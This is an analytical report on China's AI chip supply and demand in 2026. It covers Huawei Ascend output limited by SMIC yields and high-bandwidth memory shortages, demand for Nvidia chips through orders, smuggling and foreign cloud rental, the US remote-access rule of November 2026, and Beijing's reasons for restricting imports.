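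SMIC's best process in volume production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin. To print finer features, TSMC uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it is barred from exporting them to China. SMIC has to expose each layer several times with an older type of machine, which takes longer and creates more chances for a defect. SMIC needs about eight months from starting a wafer to a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

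The share of dies that work (the yield) falls steeply as dies get larger, because a large die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI assumes for illustration that 70 per cent of Huawei's 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same density of defects, about 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, but only 18 per cent of 665-square-millimetre ones. Huawei could therefore roughly double its yield by shrinking its dies from 665 to 400 square millimetres.

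Even so, SMIC probably has enough wafer capacity. A wafer holds about 140 of the smaller dies, and about 50 of them would work at that yield. The 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would need three million dies, or 5,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, so the Ascends would take about 8 per cent of the 2026 capacity. They compete for those wafers with Cambricon's chips and Huawei's own phone chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but Huawei is also building its own factories.

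### High-bandwidth memory

Memory is the tighter limit. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Washington restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The industry had leaked the plan that July, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), and Chinese companies used the months in between to stockpile.

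Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies accumulated more than 10 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and that Huawei will use up its share in 2026. Most of the stock is an older type of HBM that fits the Ascend 910C but not the 950DT, which is why Huawei is still making the 910C.

Huawei's next source of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker. In August 2026 The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type used in the H200. Two months later, Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited two people who said as little as 20 per cent of its output was usable. Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*, gives the range in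 the Reuters story as 20 to 30 per cent, against about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs about 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers as SK Hynix to make the same number of usable chips. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like the previous generation, one of Reuters' sources said, and CXMT expected only limited production by the end of the year.

Huawei also found a way to use less HBM. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory its own HBM technology, but Epoch AI thinks it is probably closer to the low-power memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT already makes in volume. Epoch AI bases this on the chip's low bandwidth and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM.

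Rising chip prices show how scarce HBM has become. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20 to 50 per cent more than two months earlier, according to Reuters' *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The 950PR has the same compute dies but cost only about 80,000 yuan. The 950DT's better memory probably accounts for most of the difference.

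The third source is smuggling. In November The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, and had asked some of those customers to find the memory themselves. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who said the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. A 950DT needs four stacks, so at that price its memory would cost $16,000, more than 40% of the card's quoted price. Both Korean companies said they comply with export rules. The report gave no figure for how much memory is smuggled.

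Beijing has pressed Washington to relax the HBM restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. This is consistent with Beijing preferring to remove the bottleneck in its own industry rather than buy finished chips.

### Packaging and imported tools

Packaging joins the compute dies and memory stacks on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections. A faulty connection can waste good dies and scarce HBM, so poor packaging makes the memory shortage worse. China has large, experienced packaging companies, but Huawei will soon need more from them. It plans for the Ascend 970, due in 2028, to perform four times as well as the Ascend 950, while SMIC's next process will increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent. Most of the gain must come from larger dies or from more dies in each package.

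In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack compute dies on top of one another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool. Epoch AI does not expect a stacked Ascend until 2030. Nvidia's Feynman generation will reportedly stack denser dies in 2028.

China's domestic chip production depends on foreign equipment. According to The Decoder, Chinese factories stocked up on chipmaking machines while Japan and the Netherlands were slow to match American controls. RAND reports that sanctioned companies built physical bridges to neighbouring factories that were still allowed to buy the machines. Machines already in China can keep running, but they need foreign parts and servicing, and the memory chipmaker CXMT needs more machines to expand.

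The controls leave most machines for bonding stacked dies unrestricted, but some of the equipment that makes the vertical connections in HBM needs a licence. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch company that leads in one type of bonding machine, rose from 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the last quarter. Chinese engineers are also trying to build an EUV machine, the most important machine China lacks. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype, which had yet to produce a working chip. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese EUV machines to matter before 2030.

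### How many chips will Huawei make?

Published forecasts for 2026 range from one to two million Ascends. The table also converts each one into H200 equivalents by rated arithmetic speed.

| Forecast | Chips in 2026 | H200 equivalents in 2026 | Chips in 2027 | H200 equivalents in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council on Foreign Relations, median | 1 million | about 650,000 | 2 million | about 1 million |
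| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 2 million | about 1.3 million | 4 million | about 2 million |
| Epoch AI, all memory sources | 1.5 million | 880,000 | – | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 240,000 | about 120,000 | – | – |

Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Epoch AI cites. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* gives 750,000 for Huawei's newest chips, which matches Epoch AI's number for the 950PR alone.

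Forecasters disagree partly because some count dies and others count finished chips, and they do not always say which. Most current Ascend chips contain two dies. SemiAnalysis thought that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because it lacked HBM. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, enough for about 800,000 two-die chips.

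The forecasts also make different assumptions about memory. The Council on Foreign Relations extrapolated from public production estimates in December 2025, before the 950PR was on sale. Epoch AI added up each source of memory, including smuggled HBM. It inferred the smuggled volume from unexplained jumps in revenue at two Samsung distributors, and calls that estimate highly speculative.

Later data favour the higher numbers. The Council's median for 2025 was 400,000 chips, and it presented 800,000 as an aggressive assumption. IDC's market shares imply that Huawei shipped about 800,000 cards that year, although IDC may count some less powerful products. IDC's figure of 572,000 for the first half of 2026 also fits 1.5 million for the year if output rises in the second half. Huawei's projection of $12 billion in AI processor revenue fits that total too, because the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch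 AI's forecast would sell for about $12.5 billion at prices from the start of the year.

The forecast for Huawei's 950DT chip is more doubtful. Epoch AI expects Chinese suppliers to make enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 240,000 of these chips in 2026, but CXMT was still preparing limited production of HBM3E in late October. Huawei will probably miss that number unless CXMT can supply enough of an older type of HBM.

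Forecasts for 2027 disagree on whether output will rise or fall. The Council assumes that it will double. Epoch AI points out that once the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone, Huawei's output of chips that use HBM will be limited by how much CXMT and smugglers can supply. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Whether that replaces the stockpile in time depends largely on yields.

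### Huawei's output in H200 equivalents

Multiplying the number of chips of each model by that model's speed relative to an H200 puts Huawei's output and the chips Washington has licensed on the same scale. The chip counts come from Epoch AI. The 950 does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second and the H200 does 1,979 trillion, a ratio of 0.505. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so its ratio uses 16-bit speeds, which are about 780 trillion operations a second for the 910C and 989 trillion for the H200, or 0.79.

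| Chip and source of memory | Number in 2026 | Speed relative to H200 | H200 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR, probably Chinese non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| 910C, stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | **1,500,000** | | **880,000** |

By coincidence, BIS had licensed almost exactly this number of chips for China by May 2026 (879,868). Those licences covered AMD's faster MI325X as well as the H200, so they amount to about a million H200 equivalents. The licensed H200s alone numbered between 272,000 and about 580,000, or 31 to 66 per cent of Huawei's output for the year.

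The comparison favors Huawei. If all its chips fell as far short of their ratings as the 910C did in DeepSeek's tests, the total would drop to about 670,000. The 950PR is also poorly suited to training. Without it, Huawei's output is about 500,000 H200 equivalents. If the number of licensed H200s was near the top of the range, they could have more than doubled the supply of training chips.

Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips, which implies a national total of about 1.1 million H200 equivalents. Exporters had asked BIS for permission to sell 3.44 million H200s and MI325Xs to Chinese buyers, or between 3.4 and 4.6 million H200 equivalents. Domestic output is therefore between a quarter and a third of what those buyers sought from American suppliers, and would have fallen short even if they needed only half as much.

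Between 30,000 and 60,000 H200s seem to have reached large companies on the mainland by early November. That equals about two to four weeks of Huawei's production.

### Moving a model from CUDA to CANN

Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA software is CANN, first released in 2018. Most developers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework that passes each operation to the chip maker's software. Moving to Huawei's Ascend chips can be fairly simple for common operations, because Huawei supplies its own versions of them.

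The difficult part of moving a large model from Nvidia's chips to Ascend is rewriting the code that makes it fast, such as the routines that send each word to the right experts within the model. Engineers may also have to change the number format, since the 910C lacks an 8-bit mode that many recent models use. Then they divide the model among a larger number of less powerful chips and check that the results still match. Software greatly affects speed even on identical hardware. Epoch AI cites a test in which one Nvidia rack produced 1,920 words or word fragments a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

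Switching from Nvidia to Ascend chips is easier for inference than for training. A company can move inference one model at a time, compare each model's answers on Ascend with the original's, and fix any differences. In training, small numerical errors can build up over weeks, a fault in one chip can halt thousands of others, and a failed run may set the company back by months.

Huawei is trying to reduce the work. It designed the 950 to support the way CUDA programs organise calculations, although this takes up space on the die. It has also open-sourced many parts of CANN, so outside developers can find and fix faults.

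### Models trained and served on Chinese chips

In the best-known failure, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025 but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek then went back to Nvidia, according to Epoch AI. The attempt used chips older than the 950DT, so it does not prove that the 950DT will fail too.

Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 its researchers described training Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. They used 30 per cent of the chips' theoretical speed and reported results comparable to those of DeepSeek's R1. This shows that training a large model on Ascend is possible, at least for the engineers who know the chips best. In January 2026 Zhipu, an independent Chinese developer, said it had trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on Ascend,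 though image generators are usually much smaller than leading language models.

There is stronger evidence that domestic chips are being used for inference. When DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V3.2 model in September 2025, both Huawei and Cambricon had software ready to run it that day. ByteDance is buying 100,000 chips in 2026 from Iluvatar CoreX, one of the smaller Chinese designers, according to a source in the September Reuters story. As 观察者网 notes, that is twice the number expected in June, when Reuters reported that the chips were mainly for inference in ByteDance's chatbot Doubao. Huawei and Cambricon supply ByteDance with more chips than that.

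The July 2026 plan to allow limited H200 purchases fits this pattern. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) saw it as a temporary way to ease the shortage of chips for advanced training while Chinese suppliers improved.

### Will the gap last?

The case for a lasting gap rests on scale as well as quality. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026, so Huawei's 880,000 would be less than 4 per cent of that. Even in an optimistic scenario where China's wafer capacity for HBM grows 18-fold between the end of 2026 and 2030, Huawei's 2030 output would be 12 to 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even if Huawei increased its chip production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. The Council's argument supports keeping the controls, and its 2025 estimate was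 probably too low, but its high scenario leads to much the same conclusion.

Others doubt that the controls can hold Huawei back for long. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* supports the controls but argues that they can at best slow Huawei and SMIC. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* says China has responded to the controls with an all-out effort to replace foreign chips.

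Protected demand could strengthen that effort. Procurement rules and limits on Nvidia give Huawei guaranteed buyers for chips that would struggle in an open market, and the revenue funds the next generation. These buyers also report faults in CANN and push Huawei to fix them, much as American laboratories helped Nvidia improve CUDA. Epoch AI, which expects the hardware gap to last, thinks this could raise the actual performance of Ascend chips faster than their specifications suggest. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Xu as saying that Ascend already outsells Nvidia in China, although IDC still had Nvidia slightly ahead in the first half of 2026.

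However, demand cannot produce memory that nobody in China knows how to make in volume. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that it could not keep up with orders. While supply limits sales, guaranteeing more customers mainly raises prices. In the longer run, the guarantee helps by giving CXMT and SMIC a reason to invest before their products are competitive.

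The answer also depends on which Nvidia chip domestic chips are compared with. Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia's newest products, but Washington is offering China the H200, which dates from 2024, rather than those. In late 2025, both the Council on Foreign Relations and ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* expected Huawei to need until the end of 2027 to match chips of that generation. Huawei has since brought the Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). The company says each 960 chip will be about twice as powerful as its predecessor, which would match the H200's arithmetic performance. How many Huawei can sell will depend on CXMT's yields and on how much Korean memory its customers can find.

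## How much do Chinese companies still want Nvidia's chips?

Chinese technology companies want far more Nvidia chips, even weak ones, than they can get. By October 2026 they had ordered more than six million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, and an H200 server on China's unofficial market cost about three times as much as a year earlier. They also rent Nvidia chips abroad and use smuggled ones, and these two sources together may provide about half of China's AI computing power. New American rules now put access to the rented chips at risk.

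### What a company leaves out of its sums

When Alibaba chooses between Nvidia and Huawei chips, it compares prices, electricity bills, the work of adapting its software and the risk of falling behind ByteDance. It may also consider the risk that the US government cuts off its supply, since it would bear that loss itself. But it has little reason to consider how its choice affects other Chinese companies. If it buys from Nvidia, Huawei gets less revenue and has fewer users reporting faults, so those companies later have a slightly worse domestic alternative.

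Suppose ten companies of equal size each save 100 million yuan by buying Nvidia chips instead of Chinese ones. Each order also slows the development of Chinese chips, which costs the ten companies a total of 150 million yuan, split equally. A company that buys Nvidia bears only 15 million yuan of that cost, so buying makes sense. But if all ten buy Nvidia, each saves 100 million yuan and loses 150 million. They would all be better off if they all bought Chinese chips, but none would gain by switching alone. If each order cost the group only 50 million yuan, buying Nvidia would be best for the group too.

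Chinese companies' demand for Nvidia's chips shows how much Beijing's restrictions hurt them, but not whether the restrictions are a mistake. The companies' interests and Beijing's overlap most at Alibaba and Baidu, which own chip designers and so gain directly when Chinese chips improve.

### Six million workstation cards

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s by 20 October 2026, according to two people cited in Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). At about $11,400 each, the cards would cost more than $35 billion. Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards in total, which would cost roughly $68 billion at the same price.

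Nvidia cannot make that many. One source told Reuters that it could produce at most 3 million cards worldwide in 2027, and another said it had warned partners to expect only 5 to 10 per cent of what they had requested. Two of the sources expected Nvidia to give much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC to its newer Rubin chips. *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nvidia planned to send samples in December and begin commercial deliveries in the first quarter of 2027. The 1 per cent figure reported in November seems to cover only the first four months, with tens of thousands of cards arriving by early 2027, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), so it may not mean that Nvidia has cut its earlier estimate.

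Like the H200 licence requests, these orders probably overstate demand. If a supplier fills the same share of every order, a company that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive 10 per cent of its order has a reason to order a million. Its rivals have the same incentive, and as orders grow, the supplier can fill a smaller share of each, which gives everyone a reason to order still more. Buyers may also place the same order with several distributors and cancel the extras later. If every Chinese customer had inflated its order tenfold, they would need 600,000 of the 6 million cards ordered.

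Even so, the orders are good evidence that demand has grown since 2025. Reuters' sources said Chinese companies showed little interest that year in the similar RTX Pro 6000D, because they hoped Washington would allow something better. *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026) reports that they also thought it cost too much for its performance. Nvidia has since stopped making the 6000D, and the card's price in China has doubled. At least one RTX Pro 5500 order is also public. On 13 October, Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology disclosed that it was buying 20,000 of the cards and warned investors that shortages or foreign regulations might delay or reduce the delivery.

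The companies mainly want the cards for inference, the work Beijing most wants them to do on Chinese chips. Huawei's 950PR is designed for part of the same work and costs about 80,000 yuan, almost the same as Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500. Huawei's chip has 50% more memory, slightly higher memory bandwidth and probably faster arithmetic. Based on specifications alone, few companies would choose Nvidia's card. They may be ordering it because their programs already run on CUDA, or because Huawei cannot supply enough chips.

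Each card does at most about a fifth as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H200, so 6 million cards would provide the computing power of about 1.3 million H200s. If only 5 to 10 per cent of the cards were delivered, they would provide the computing power of 60,000 to 130,000 H200s.

### What the unofficial market charges

Prices are harder to inflate than orders, because a buyer has to pay them. An eight-chip H200 server was on offer for more than 6 million yuan (about $890,000) at the end of October 2026. Servers with Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan, one person told Reuters in a story carried by AsiaOne.

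The Financial Times found a similar price for Blackwell. Sputnik's Chinese service, which relayed the story, reported that a system with Nvidia's B300 chips cost about $600,000 on the international market in October and about $2.8 million in China. Sputnik described it as a rack-scale system, but the price fits an eight-chip server much better than a 72-chip rack.

This gap between Chinese and foreign prices is more informative than the rise in the H200's price over time. A worldwide memory shortage has made AI chips, including Huawei's, more expensive everywhere, so some of the H200's threefold rise may have nothing to do with export controls. But that shortage cannot explain why the same B300 system costs nearly five times as much in China as elsewhere. Scarcity inside China, together with what smugglers and middlemen charge for their risk, can explain the difference.

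Prices also allow a rough comparison with Huawei:

| Chip | Price in China per chip (yuan) | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Yuan per trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 250,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Nvidia H200 | 750,000, with its share of the server | 1,979 | about 380 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2.4 million, with its share of the server | about 4,500 to 5,000 | about 470 to 530 |

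Chinese buyers seem willing to pay about 50 per cent more for the same amount of raw computing power on an H200 than on Huawei's best chip, and about twice as much on a B300. The true premiums are somewhat smaller, since the Nvidia prices include the rest of the server. Nvidia's better software, faster memory and longer record of reliable training runs could all justify paying more.

These figures are asking prices, each from one or a few unnamed people, and a seller may have settled for less. They also come from a small market, where the price depends on the few buyers who need chips most urgently. Even if one company would pay 750,000 yuan for one more H200, Chinese companies might not buy 600,000 of them at that price. If Beijing admitted the chips reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the price would probably collapse. Anyone who paid 6 million yuan for a server in October was therefore betting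 that Beijing would not admit them soon.

A higher price can mean that demand has risen or that supply has fallen. Chinese customs began checking ports for smuggled chips in October 2025, just as the year of rising prices began, so Beijing may have caused part of the increase by reducing supply.

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can use Nvidia's newest chips without importing them. For example, a cloud company in Malaysia buys the chips and installs them in a local data centre. Engineers in Beijing send their data and programs to the data centre over the internet and download the trained model. This suits training because a delay of a fraction of a second doesn't matter in a job that lasts weeks.

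Renting also avoided the need for an American licence, because a tenant uses chips without receiving them. Chinese companies have needed a licence to receive advanced chips at foreign sites since November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) quotes Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican who introduced a bill to close this gap, as saying that it let China "access our tech through the cloud".

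The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented capacity abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's computing power in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent by 2027 (Garcia Herrero, 2026, *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*). About two-thirds of the overseas demand goes to Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has known Chinese owners or tenants. If every unidentified tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63 per cent.

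The companies have committed large sums to this route. Fifteen Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion towards a loan to ByteDance, reportedly for data centres in Southeast Asia. Their share was 64 per cent, which implies a total of nearly $30 billion. A loan of that size is stronger evidence of demand than an order for cards that may never be delivered.

### Smuggling and intermediaries

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most thorough study of smuggling, puts the likely number of H100 equivalents that reached China illegally by the end of 2025 at 660,000, which would be about a third of China's computing power. Its 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, but much smuggling goes undetected. An earlier study by CNAS (2025), a Washington research group, found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese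 online marketplaces. The advertised stock came to about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considered the data unreliable.

Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* uses trade statistics as a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could easily produce such a gap, because the exporter has to hide the destination from Malaysian and American officials, while until late 2025 the importer could declare the servers to Chinese customs and pay the duty. The gap could also have innocent explanations, such as Malaysia recording servers as exports to Singapore before a trader sent them on. If the whole $3.2 billion gap were smuggled eight-chip servers at $300,000 each, that would be about 85,000 chips, a small part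 of Epoch AI's total.

The same companies can be involved in both renting and smuggling. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Alice Huang founded it in 2023, and Nvidia approved it as a partner within four days, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Jensen Huang's ties to her came under scrutiny before he resigned in November.

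### Nvidia's 51 per cent rule

On 3 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 per cent of their services to non-Chinese customers. The rule applies only to new contracts, and Nvidia's sales staff delivered it verbally, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. Like Beijing's guidance on the H20, the instruction left no document to challenge. The newspaper cited five people, and Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report.

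The rule limits the Chinese share of a provider's business, not the amount. A provider with 100,000 chips could still rent 49,000 to ByteDance if it found other customers for the rest. That is hard in Southeast Asia, where some providers built their businesses around Chinese customers. A Singapore group told the Financial Times that it was hard to find enough non-Chinese customers outside the United States. Another report quotes one provider as saying the rule "will definitely hurt business" (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*).

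### The American rule of November 2026

Two weeks later, on 16 November, the US government went further and issued its rule on remote access. Trump left the same day for a summit with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The rule appeared under the Commerce Department's name, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

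*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The bureau will consider applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. Data centres also need a licence if they start serving such companies after receiving the chips.

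The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H200 scores about 15,800, so Chinese customers can share about 760 of them before the rule applies. Those chips and their servers would draw about one megawatt, whereas a large AI data centre draws hundreds. BIS adds together the processing performance of sites that are networked to work as one, but a Chinese laboratory could still rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites. These would be useful for inference but poor for a large training run, because chips at different sites could not exchange results fast enough.

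The threshold also makes Nvidia's 51 per cent rule irrelevant for many providers. A data centre with 2,000 H200s could rent 980 of them to Chinese customers under that rule, but it would need a BIS licence to rent them more than about 760.

New shipments came under the rule on 19 November, but data centres already serving Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the legality of those earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

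A separate provision requires a licence for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. The requirement applies whoever the data centre's customers are, but American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The provision is aimed at smuggling as well as renting, because it lets BIS examine a buyer like Megaspeed before the chips leave.

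The largest gap in the rule is its exemption for commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or products to show a user. BIS says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. But ByteDance and Alibaba both run huge recommender systems, and the same chips can often train a language model. To catch this, the cloud company renting out the chips would have to know what its customer was running, which cloud companies do not always monitor.

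It is too early to measure the rule's effect. No licensing decisions under it were public by early December. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that Malaysia attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and that investors and lenders there are reassessing projects that depend on Chinese customers.

### How large is the outside option?

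Two estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put China's total computing power at 2.7 to 2.8 million H100 equivalents. One adds up chip supplies, including smuggled chips and foreign cloud services, and the other works backwards from what Chinese companies use computing power for. The analyst who made the second estimate acknowledges that it relies heavily on guesswork, but the two analysts did not share their numbers until both had finished.

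If 23 per cent of the lower total is abroad, Chinese companies rent about 620,000 H100 equivalents. That leaves about 2.1 million in China, of which Epoch AI's 660,000 smuggled chips would be about a third, the same share that Epoch AI gives. The estimates cover slightly different dates, but they fit together well enough for a rough account. Since the H100 matches the H200 in arithmetic, the sources can share one scale:

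| Source of Nvidia computing power | H200 equivalents | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad, 2026 | about 620,000 | Down from early 2027 if BIS refuses licences |
| Smuggled by the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Chips in place keep working; new supply is getting harder |
| RTX Pro 5500, if Nvidia fills 5 to 10 per cent of orders | 60,000 to 130,000 at most | Up from 2027 |
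| H200s in mainland China by early November 2026 | 30,000 to 60,000 | Depends on Beijing; Nvidia has stopped shipping |

Rented and smuggled chips together come to about 1.3 million H200 equivalents, or nearly half of ChinaTalk's total. Because the amount of smuggling is uncertain, the share could plausibly be anywhere from two-fifths to two-thirds. The combined 1.3 million is more than all Chinese chipmakers are likely to produce in 2026, and more than the one million chips that the Institute for Progress (2026) thought the January licensing rule could allow into China.

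Chinese companies still have little AI computing power by American standards. They owned just over 5 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggled chips would raise their share to about 8 per cent.

The supply of smuggled and rented Nvidia chips in Chinese companies' outside option will probably shrink soon, and the rented chips are most at risk. A company renting chips in Malaysia can lose access if its provider fails to get a licence, whereas servers already smuggled into China keep running whatever Washington decides. If Chinese companies lost half their rented capacity, they would need about 310,000 H200s to replace the raw computing power, five to ten times as many as had reached the large companies by November. Those H200s would still not fully replace rented Blackwell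 chips, which are faster and have more memory.

Huawei's growing output reduces the need for Nvidia's chips, but mostly for inference, while the rented chips are valuable mainly for training. For companies that train large models, the November rule has therefore made a licensed H200 more valuable than it was in the summer, provided Beijing lets them import it.

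## Why would Beijing refuse chips that its companies want?

Beijing probably refuses Nvidia's chips mainly to keep customers and programmers for Chinese chipmakers, so that China will depend less on the United States later. It seems to relax this policy when a shortage of computing power begins to hurt its AI companies. Officials have not published their reasons, and other explanations have serious advocates: a wish for better terms from Washington, anger at an American insult, disagreement inside the Chinese government, and worries about security. Each motive would lead Beijing to treat the various chips in a different way, so its conduct is some evidence of which motives matter most.

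### Orders that Huawei learns from

Economists have argued for protecting young industries since the eighteenth century. A new manufacturer's products are expensive and unreliable because it has little experience, and it improves by making more. If established foreign rivals take the orders, it doesn't get that experience. A government can keep the rivals out for a while, but its own buyers then pay more for worse goods. AI chip makers learn from their customers as well as in their factories. Huawei, for example, improves its CANN software partly by hearing what goes wrong when other companies use it.

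The motive press reports give most often is protecting China's domestic chip industry. The H200's import delays stemmed partly from Chinese concerns that a flood of American processors would hold that industry back, according to the July 2026 Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The Financial Times account in Deccan Chronicle gives the same reason for Beijing's wish to keep H200s off the mainland. Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, argues that Beijing wants to push Nvidia out eventually but cannot yet do without its chips, according to EconoTimes' *China Seeks to Push Out Nvidia but Still Needs U.S. AI Chips* (2026). Huawei wants American chips blocked so that Chinese companies buy its own, while Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek urgently need Nvidia's. Feng reports that Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who specialises in export controls, told the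 South China Morning Post that Beijing might admit H200s because domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

Protecting domestic chipmakers' orders cannot be Beijing's only motive, because in 2026 it came close to keeping out chips that would not have taken any orders from them. SMIC was running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to a Maybank analyst in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Even if Chinese buyers needed only half of what exporters had applied to sell them, domestic supply fell short by the equivalent of at least 600,000 H200s. Beijing could therefore have admitted all the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong without Huawei losing a sale that year.

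Nvidia imports could hurt Huawei in two ways even if they take no sales from it now. An H200 bought in 2026 may still be working in 2030, when Huawei could have chips to spare, and so could displace a later Huawei sale. A company with 100,000 H200s also has little reason to spend months of its engineers' scarce time making its training code run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei then learns nothing from that company. On this view, Beijing is protecting the effort that programmers put into Chinese chips more than it is protecting this year's sales.

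### What Washington grants, it can withdraw

In May 2018, weeks after Washington cut off the telecommunications company ZTE from American parts, Xi Jinping told an audience of scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. Two years earlier, he had called dependence on others for core technology China's greatest hidden danger. Both speeches came before the first American controls on AI chips.

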